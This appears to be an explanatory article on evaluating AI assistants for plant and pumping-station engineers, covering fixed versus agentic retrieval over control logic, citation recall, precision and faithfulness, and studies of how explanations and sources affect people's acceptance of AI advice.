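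Fu and Gabriel acknowledge that this was not a fair comparison of two ways of reading the same source. A vision model may still be useful when no structured export exists, but the comparison shows why teams should look for the source of record before choosing an AI model. A more accurate model would have avoided some of the errors in reading the PDF, but it couldn't have recovered internal names that the PDF doesn't contain.

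The developers label each database with its version and rebuild it from a new export whenever the control logic changes, so an answer never mixes two configurations. Someone still has to notice the change and make the export. Since building the database takes less than a minute, a plant could reasonably export and rebuild every night as well as after each known change.

### Fixed retrieval compared with an agent

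The developers also replaced an earlier way of searching the database, in which a language model worked as an agent, choosing which search to run, reading the result and deciding whether to search again. The current system recognises eight kinds of request, such as what produces a signal, what uses it or how two points are connected. It identifies the kind with simple rules where it can and with a language model otherwise. Fixed software then looks up the names and runs the search, and a language model explains the result.

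Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, running each question three times. Both versions used the same language model and database.

| Measure | Agent | Fixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Overlap in evidence between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
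| Average number of database requests | 9.1 | 2.0 |

The overlap is the number of items that two runs both retrieved, divided by the number that either retrieved. At 0.61, two runs that each retrieved 100 items would have about 76 in common. An engineer who asked the agent the same question twice could therefore get noticeably different evidence. The agent made as many as 31 database requests for a single question and sometimes answered without making any.

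The system could return the same evidence every time and still be wrong. For example, it could confuse "what does this signal feed?" with "what feeds this signal?" and return the wrong blocks each time. Consistency makes such a mistake easier to fix, because a developer can reproduce exactly what the engineer saw.

The correctness scores are weaker evidence than the figures for overlap and speed. Another language model assigned them by comparing each answer with the database and a software-generated reference answer, and no independent person reviewed the scores. The questions all concerned the area around one alarm and came from templates that matched the system's eight operations. Engineers' own questions would be more varied, and fixed retrieval could not answer some of them. An agent might do better on those, or the system might have to decline them.

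To avoid giving unsupported answers, the system can reject a request that fits none of the eight kinds, and it stops if it can't find a name. If a name is ambiguous, it lists the possibilities and asks the engineer to choose. In one controller, the block name RUNG_1 appears in more than 150 places, so a silent guess would usually be wrong. The software also limits the size of each search, for example to 150 items, and records whether it cut the result short. The screen should show when this happens, since a shortened trace may leave out the actual cause.

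### Tracing a valve trip

Fu and Gabriel tested the assistant on an October 2025 trip at a unit that now uses the system. The trip involved a compressor bleed valve, which releases air from the turbine's compressor. The protection signal, L86CBPS_F_A, indicates that the valve's measured position disagrees with the position the controller commanded.

When asked what produces this signal, the assistant traced it back through two blocks that only pass a value along. Behind them was a block called RUNG_29, which contains the equation

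(A + D) * ~B * C

Here + means "or", * means "and", and ~ means "not". The signal becomes true if A or D is true, B is false, and C is true. The table summarizes the published evidence on each input.

| Input | Signal name | Value needed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90CB1.POS_CV_DH | True, unless D is true | Recorded command and position values disagree |
| D | L86CB1PS_F | True, unless A is true | This is the block's own output, fed back as an input |
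| B | L14HS_CBV | False | No recorded value |
| C | L14HT_CBV | True | No recorded value |

Input D can keep the signal true but can't start it, because D is false until the block's output has become true. Something must therefore have made A true first. That is all anyone can learn about a particular trip from the control logic, so someone has to look at the recorded measurements to find out what happened in October.

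A separate analysis tool retrieved these measurements. The commanded position had fallen from 100 to 40, while the measured position stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel conclude that the valve did not move before the trip. The gap of 57 is good evidence that A became true, although the published trace doesn't show how large the gap had to be or how long it had to last.

The records don't show why the two values disagreed. A valve stuck in place would produce these readings, but so would a position sensor stuck at 97 while the valve moved normally. An engineer would want to inspect the valve or find another measurement that depends on its position before ordering a replacement.

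The trace also lets her work out the values of B and C. If the controller was running the exported logic and the signal became true, B was false and C was true at that moment. She could confirm this from the plant's records if she knew what the two signals measure.

### Explanations of signal names

The assistant's written answer describes signal C as a "high-temperature condition" and signal B as a "high-speed condition". It describes a group of signals further back, with names such as TNK14HS2_SEL, as tank level and pressure indicators. None of the evidence displayed with the answer establishes these meanings. The model may have inferred them from the letters in the names, reading HT as "high temperature" and TNK as "tank".

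Engineers who work with similar turbines use the names differently. In the online forum thread *When Will 88CR start?*, a contributor called Neo gives another site's description of L14HT as "Cooldown slow roll start speed relay". The same post lists two settings, TNK14HT1 and TNK14HT2, with values of 8.4 and 3.2, which another contributor interprets as percentages of full shaft speed. Elsewhere in the thread, L14HS indicates that the turbine has reached synchronous speed, at which its generator matches the grid. Combined Cycle Journal's *Troubleshooting Speedtronic Mark I and II control systems* also lists 14HS among the speed relays on older GE turbines.

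If the signals mean the same thing at the plant in the trace, C is true once the shaft turns faster than a slow roll, and B is true once it reaches operating speed. The valve could then cause this trip only between those two speeds, while the turbine was starting up or slowing down. A contributor to another forum discussion, *Turbine trip*, describes a similar rule for a bleed valve at a different unit, where the fault trips the turbine below 95% speed but only raises an alarm above that.

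The plant's list of signals isn't public, and names can vary between sites, so this evidence doesn't prove the assistant wrong, but it does make "high temperature" and "tank level" unlikely. If the assistant is wrong, an engineer who believed its answer would look for a high temperature around the time of the trip when she should be looking at shaft speed.

The equation and the list of inputs would still be correct. Fu and Gabriel state that the model's prose may contain errors and that only the retrieved evidence is fixed. But a reader who sees an accurate diagram next to a confidently worded explanation may well assume that the diagram supports all of it. The scoring in the 40-question comparison penalised answers that contradicted the reference or the database, so it might also miss a wrong meaning for a name that neither one defines.

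An explanation of a signal name is a claim, so it needs its own source. The Block Pin Report describes block inputs and outputs, and the software could print these descriptions word for word beside the signal names. However, an experienced contributor to Neo's discussion warns that GE's descriptions can be "very misleading, even downright wrong". The logic that sets a signal is better evidence of its meaning. The assistant can already retrieve this logic, so an engineer who wanted to know what L14HT measures could ask what produces it and see whether the inputs come from speed or temperature sensors. When neither the description nor the logic settles the meaning, the assistant should print the name without explaining it.

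## Testing whether citations support the advice

In the valve trip, the assistant displayed accurate evidence beside an explanation that the evidence didn't support. To find such errors, a tester has to open each source and compare it with the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. When someone will act on the advice, it also helps to ask what the answer omits and what influenced it.

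| Question | A test at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software opens the procedure and finds clause 6.2 |
| Does it say this? | A person or an automatic judge compares the clause with the claim |
| Does it apply here and now? | Software compares the revision with the register, and an engineer confirms that the clause covers this type of pump |
| Is anything decisive left out? | An engineer looks for exceptions and for readings that point the other way |
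| Did it influence the answer? | A developer changes the limit in a test copy and sees whether the advice changes |

The checks are ordered roughly by how much effort they take. Software can check thousands of links overnight, but noticing a missing exception takes someone who knows pumps, and she shouldn't have to spend time on a cited clause that doesn't exist.

### Citation recall and citation precision

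Most published tests mainly check whether the cited source supports the claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for this in ALCE, a benchmark for systems that answer questions with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

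To calculate recall, a judge reads all the passages cited for a statement together and decides whether the statement follows from them. The statement scores 1 if it does, and 0 if it doesn't or if it has no citation. Recall is the average score over all statements.

Precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if the statement has full support and the citation either supports the statement on its own or is needed for the other citations to fully support it. Otherwise it scores 0.

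Suppose the pump assistant makes four statements with five citations.

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing has been at 92 °C for 12 minutes | Log of sensor T1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The pump must stop after 10 minutes above 90 °C | Revision 4, clause 6.2; revision 4, clause 2.1 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The standby pump is available | Maintenance record | Yes | 1 of 1 |
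| Vibration is normal | Log of sensor T1 | No, the log contains only temperatures | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 0.75. Clause 2.1 scores 0 because it can't support the limit alone (it only describes where the sensors are) and clause 6.2 supports the limit without it. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 0.60.

Precision doesn't require the smallest possible set of citations. If the assistant had cited clause 6.2 and a wall chart that repeats it in full, both would score 1. Gao and colleagues allow this because writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may welcome them. But if the chart gave the 90 °C limit and not the 10 minutes, it would score 0 when cited with clause 6.2, even though a person might find it useful as partial support.

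Both scores weight all statements equally. A false assurance about vibration could lead the station to lose a pump, but it would lower recall no more than an unsupported remark about the pump's age. It would be sensible for the station to separately score the statements that decide the action.

### A perfect score for an outdated limit

If the assistant drops the vibration statement and the citation to clause 2.1, both scores rise to 1.0, but the advice still relies on revision 4 and is still wrong. Clause 6.2 of revision 4 sets a limit of 90 °C, so the judge correctly finds support. Neither formula accounts for revision 5.

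Lawyers have the same problem with overruled cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools and called an answer "misgrounded" if it misinterpreted a cited source or cited one that did not apply. In one example, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing a real, still valid case, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A checker that only compared the answer with the cited text could easily pass it.

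Hiding outdated sources can make errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes gave rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing each statement and suppresses any that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. The lawyer would then see the claim without the link that could show it was outdated. If the pumping station filters revision 4 out of its citations, it also has to remove the advice based on revision 4.

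A source can also be current but wrong for the user's location. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from published research, and gave their location in each query. Searches from the United States scored higher for alignment with management guidelines than searches from elsewhere. The study was small and the authors rated the results themselves, but the concern is reasonable, since a hospital in Kenya may not have the drugs or tests that an American guideline relies on.

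Omissions are harder to detect because every sentence may be accurate. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court did describe the law in that case, but it also struck it down, which the answer didn't mention. A judge that saw only the matching passage might rate the answer as fully supported. To detect such omissions, the judge needs at least the whole document, and for the pump it would also need the other sensor readings. The station could include test cases in which the exception in clause 6.3 applies and check whether the assistant mentions it.

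### How automatic judges decide

Gao and colleagues judged citations with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that outputs only yes or no. Its outputs matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The judge agreed with people much more closely on averages than on individual verdicts. On one set of questions, people scored the recall of ChatGPT's answers at 74.7% and the judge scored it at 75.3%, presumably because the judge's mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A judge like this can help the station choose between two assistants, but it is a poor basis for approving a single recommendation because about one verdict in seven is wrong.

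The judge also overrated a system that used it to select answers. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the software kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. A buyer should therefore avoid testing an assistant with the judge that the supplier used to tune it.

Many newer tests use a general language model as the judge and give it written instructions. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, instructs the judge not to supply missing premises and to count a source that covers only part of a claim as partial support. The judge also decides separately whether the claim is true. It may use other sources for that decision, but they can't improve the original citation's rating. Separating the two judgments would help the pumping station, where a correct limit linked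 to the wrong clause wastes the operator's time, while an incorrect limit can damage the pump.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that support is too narrow a test of a citation. In their example, an assistant cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script does support the statement, so an entailment judge gives full marks, even if the search also returned a physics book. CiteEval makes three changes:

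- The judge sees everything the search returned, so it can notice that a better source was available or that nothing better existed.
- It doesn't penalise missing citations on statements that have no retrieved source to cite, such as a repetition of the user's question or a conclusion from earlier sentences.
- It lists the citations it would add or delete, with reasons, and then rates the statement's citations from 1 to 5.

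Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,000 responses. For single statements, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.41 for the entailment judge's recall score, 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge asked about support, and 0.73 for CiteEval. Some of CiteEval's advantage comes from the human raters following its own guidelines.

CiteEval could catch the pump error if the search had returned both revisions and the judge gave precedence to the newer one. If the index contained only revision 4, the judge would have no better source to compare it with and would probably give full marks. CiteEval also exempts statements that come entirely from the model's training, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could support them. For safety-critical advice, the station would want those statements checked too, since an operator needs to know when a limit has no source.

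### Citations that fit the answer but did not produce it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from its training and then attaches a source that happens to support the answer. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. The finished answer looks the same whether or not the model used the document.

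They tested for this with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations.

1. The model answered questions from real users, based on five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage without any supporting facts.
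3. They asked the question again with the altered passage included, and checked whether the model now cited that passage for the phrase.

When the researchers altered a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. A phrase alone doesn't support a claim, so the researchers took these citations as evidence that the model was matching words.

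The abstract's figure of up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness applies only to passages that the researchers had altered, though readers could easily mistake it for a rate for ordinary answers. The inserted phrase might also change how the model processes a passage, especially one already about penguins. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this doesn't happen, and that checking it would require looking inside the model.

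van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did look inside a model, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred to write an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop. If copying a value from the first run made a citation more likely in the second, that part of the network contributed to the decision to cite.

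The decision relied heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. An early part of the network processed "Uganda" in the document, and the result affected how later parts treated "Uganda" in the question. The network's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences at the point where the model wrote it. This suggests that the model may cite a document because it is about the right subject, whether or not the answer came from it.

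In a follow-up test, the researchers took the parts of the network that promote citing and amplified them by 20%. This restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. A supplier could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

The study has limits. In the main experiment, the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them apart. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they haven't shown that the answers ignored the documents. Still, relying on matching names would be a particular problem at the pumping station, because revisions 4 and 5 name the same pump, bearing and sensors.

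### When the reader can open the source

If the operator opens clause 6.2 and confirms that it is in force and covers her case, she can act on it whether or not the model used it. The same is true of a sound argument she has checked herself.

Faithfulness matters when the station changes a document. Suppose the model learned a limit of 90 °C in training, and the station replaces revision 4 in the index with revision 5, which sets the limit at 95 °C. A model that uses the procedure will switch to the new limit, but one that answers from training will keep advising a stop at 90 °C and may cite a clause of revision 5 that mentions 90 °C for another reason, perhaps as a warning level. Its earlier citations to revision 4 were all accurate, so the station could not have found the problem by checking them.

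A developer can test for this beforehand by changing the limit to 87 °C everywhere it appears in a test copy and asking for advice about a bearing that has been at 88 °C for 12 minutes. If the assistant says the pump can keep running, it isn't following the document. Wallat and colleagues also suggest adding irrelevant documents, which shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same.

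A reader who can open the source may still be unable to judge it. Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI tools sometimes presented a party's words or actions as the court's decision. Westlaw's tool, for example, reported that a court had recognised users' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Someone without legal training might open the case, find nearly the same words and consider the claim confirmed. A model that starts with an answer and looks for matching text is probably more likely to produce such citations.

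### How often cited sources exist

Published error rates are hard to compare because studies ask different questions, and results can be out of date by the time they appear. In an audit of five chatbots in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, the chatbots' references were a median of 40% complete, according to epocrates, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. But CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers ran the test in February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026.

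*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them built on models from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't open. The researchers counted an address as invented if it also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and 3% to 13% met this test. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

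The study's two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented web addresses more often than the simpler search tools did (10.7% versus 4.8%). Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounted for nearly all of the difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, in line with the best search tools.

Ordinary software can fix many dead links in citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a link checker and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links, initially between 5% and 16%, fell below 1% for all three. In preliminary tests, a smaller model used the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. It would be safer for the software to remove dead links itself.

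Specialised clinical tools can also do well at citing references that exist. In 2026, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared the models' advice about surgery for a birth defect. Two reviewers looked up every reference and could verify all 47 from OpenEvidence, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o and 3 of 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the Gemini references they couldn't verify were vague mentions of a guideline. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references.

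*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, another 2026 study, found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines fully matched the record in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The authors call this an upper bound on reliability because they didn't check whether the papers supported the claims. But they also counted a citation with a small typing error as a failure, even if a reader could still find the right paper.

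### How often sources support the claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on a pool of 130 queries. Software matched each citation with the sentences before it and downloaded the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in those sentences. The table shows some of the results.

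| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

By the judge's count, more than half of GPT-5.4's claims lacked support. A reader who clicked on a few of its links might still reasonably trust the rest, because they would find working pages about the right subject. GPT-5.4 also did worse than the older GPT-5.2, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade improves citations.

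When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They think the models had too much material to keep track of.

The test may overstate the problem. The judge compared each claim with one source at a time, so a claim that needed two sources could fail against both, whereas Gao and colleagues would have joined the passages. Longer searches may well produce more such claims. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute rates. All of these models predate GPT-6 Astra.

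The largest of these studies on medical answers is an older one, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and automatically checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of responses lacked full support. Doctors' independent assessments were consistent with the automatic results.

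Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements came in clusters. If the 30% of statements that were unsupported had been spread at random, only about a third of three-statement responses would have been fully supported, and the share would have been lower for longer responses. Just over half of all responses were fully supported. A tester who finds one unsupported statement in a response therefore has good reason to check the others closely.

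The legal results are even older, from tests that Magesh and colleagues ran between March and May 2024. They put 202 questions to each tool and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave a false or misgrounded answer to just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool did so for one in three. These rates include wrong statements of law as well as bad citations, so they aren't directly comparable to the medical figures. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

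*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Some tests deliberately check only one step. For example, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs human raters to compare a report with the notes that the agent's parts passed to each other, without opening the web pages. This helps a developer find which part made a mistake, but the raters can't tell whether a note is faithful to its web page.

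### How many recommendations to check

Under the station's requirement sheet, testers must open every source behind 50 recommendations. If they find no bad citations, almost 6% of all recommendations could still have one, because at that rate a random sample of 50 would include none of them about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers would need to check about 300 recommendations and find no bad citations.

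Checking 300 recommendations by hand would take days, but software can confirm that each cited clause exists and that its revision is in force. The testers can then spend their time checking whether the clause supports the advice and whether anything relevant was left out. They should also deliberately add cases to the random sample, such as a procedure that changed yesterday or a pump whose standby is out of service, because these may be rare and 300 routine recommendations could easily include none.

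## How explanations and sources change what people accept

A citation can fully support a claim without helping the operator tell good advice from bad. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested how well 162 members of the US public could judge an AI system's answers with different kinds of help. The system had extracted the answers from three articles about threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place and what it recommended. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had asked the same model to produce some plausible but incorrect answers.

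One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
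| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The derived figures follow from the others. If a group accepts a share a of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

accepted = 0.7a + 0.3w

correct = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w = (accepted − correct + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60. The results are approximate because 30% is an average across participants. The researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers fits the pattern, since the explanation group detected significantly fewer of them than either other group.

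The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the groups that accepted more wrong answers made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Out of 100 answers, the full-article group would make about 14 mistakes, 8 of them by accepting a wrong answer. The passage group would make about 17, 6 of them by accepting a wrong answer, and the explanation group would make about 19, 18 of them that way.

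Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would score 95%, the full-article group 90% and the passage group 84%. A supplier could truthfully report that explanations gave the highest accuracy, even though the people who saw them accepted three in five wrong answers.

With the pumping station's earlier figures and 5% of recommendations wrong, these rates would make review worth about 1,490 per recommendation with the full document, 1,410 with passages and 940 with an explanation, before subtracting the cost of checking. The whole check cost only 100 in that example, so the time an explanation saves could not make up the difference. Review is worth slightly less with passages than with the full document because readers given passages rejected more good answers.

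Participants could not tell that the explanations were misleading them. All three groups were about equally confident, and the explanation group put more trust in the AI system that produced the answers.

The experiment probably shows explanations at their worst. The researchers told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Despite this instruction, the AI sometimes argued that a wrong answer was wrong, but most participants had no way to notice when it failed to. Participants also had little at stake, and professionals who work with such documents may be harder to persuade.

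The groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with an explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A short passage may be enough to check a temperature limit, but checking advice that depends on several clauses may require more of the procedure.

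### Showing an explanation and sources together

Many assistants show both an explanation and links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested them separately and together on 308 US adults. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants saw a response from an AI system and then chose between two possible answers. The system was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

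| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People given only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Compared with that baseline, adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources instead increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people received both sources and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was almost back to the baseline.

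Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, 65% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Visible contradictions therefore helped, but most people still missed or ignored them.

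Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people opened sources. In these cases, even people who opened a source usually answered wrong. The links led to whole web pages, so they had to find the relevant fact themselves.

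The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer. But revision 4 is outdated, and opening it would probably only make the pump operator more confident in the wrong advice. The experiment therefore supports showing sources only if something else ensures that they are current.

### When people open the evidence

People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim had two evidence documents available in the same window, one click away. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked.

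The wording of the task probably contributed to the difference. Participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which is close to an instruction to check. They also had up to five minutes for each claim and no other work to do.

Explanations still reduced checking. About 83% of those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a prose explanation. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict when it was wrong, which they did about 36% of the time overall. This suggests that an explanation does less harm when the evidence is beside it, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence protected them.

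Warren and colleagues removed source names so that familiar ones would not influence participants. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability without knowing who had produced them. An operator might likewise trust "92 °C for 12 minutes" more than "too hot" simply because it is precise. The precision is useful only if she can check the figure against the sensor reading.

People are less vigilant when checking isn't their main task. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave people an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. In a pilot with 21 participants, six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement in their instructions, and only one noticed an error that contradicted a supporting source.

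The main experiment, with 180 people, tested what happens when an assistant first asks about the user's preferences. Participants who answered its questions spent less time reviewing the response and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it broke a requirement. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the questions had covered. They felt the assistant understood them better, though their general trust in it was no higher.

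A pump assistant could easily produce the same effect. If it asks the operator whether the standby pump is available and then advises her to switch to it, she may feel that they have worked through the decision together. But her answer gives the assistant no information about whether the temperature limit is current.

### Experiments with clinicians

Expertise doesn't always protect professionals from being misled by AI, even though they know much more about their work than these participants knew about animals or earbuds. In a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, hospital clinicians read case descriptions and diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*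 (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It also reports that accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and that image explanations did not reduce the harm.

In another experiment, image explanations added almost no benefit beyond the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans with no AI (82.5% accuracy), then with AI predictions (87.7%), and then with saliency maps as well (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant.

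Written reasoning did better in a larger, more recent experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

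Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list followed its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those with step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases.

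The bare diagnosis produced similar figures of 25% to 31%, so this result does not necessarily contradict the CSIRO result, even though it appears to. The reasoning did not make radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice than a plain answer did, and there is no clear sign that it made them less likely to.

The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 13 when only the top of its ranked list counted. The rates for wrong advice therefore come from only a few cases, which were not the same in each group. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, they found no significant effect from the reasoning. But that comparison left out the cases in which support made the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage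 in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning need not cause as much overreliance as Irons and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the radiologists had the scan in front of them. If the reasoning mentioned a mass in the left lung, they could look for it and judge what it meant. The CSIRO participants who read explanations had no article to check them against.

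### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld's argument would account for much of this. They hold that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

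By this standard, the same style of explanation can succeed on one task and fail on another. If an AI system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable biography, the reader can confirm it at a glance. But if it says that a film review is favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't be sure without reading the rest, which may conclude that the film was terrible. Similarly, a reader can check a temperature limit against the clause that sets it, but probably can't confirm that a pump is safe to run from one highlighted passage.

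Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 decision tasks from published experiments. They ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

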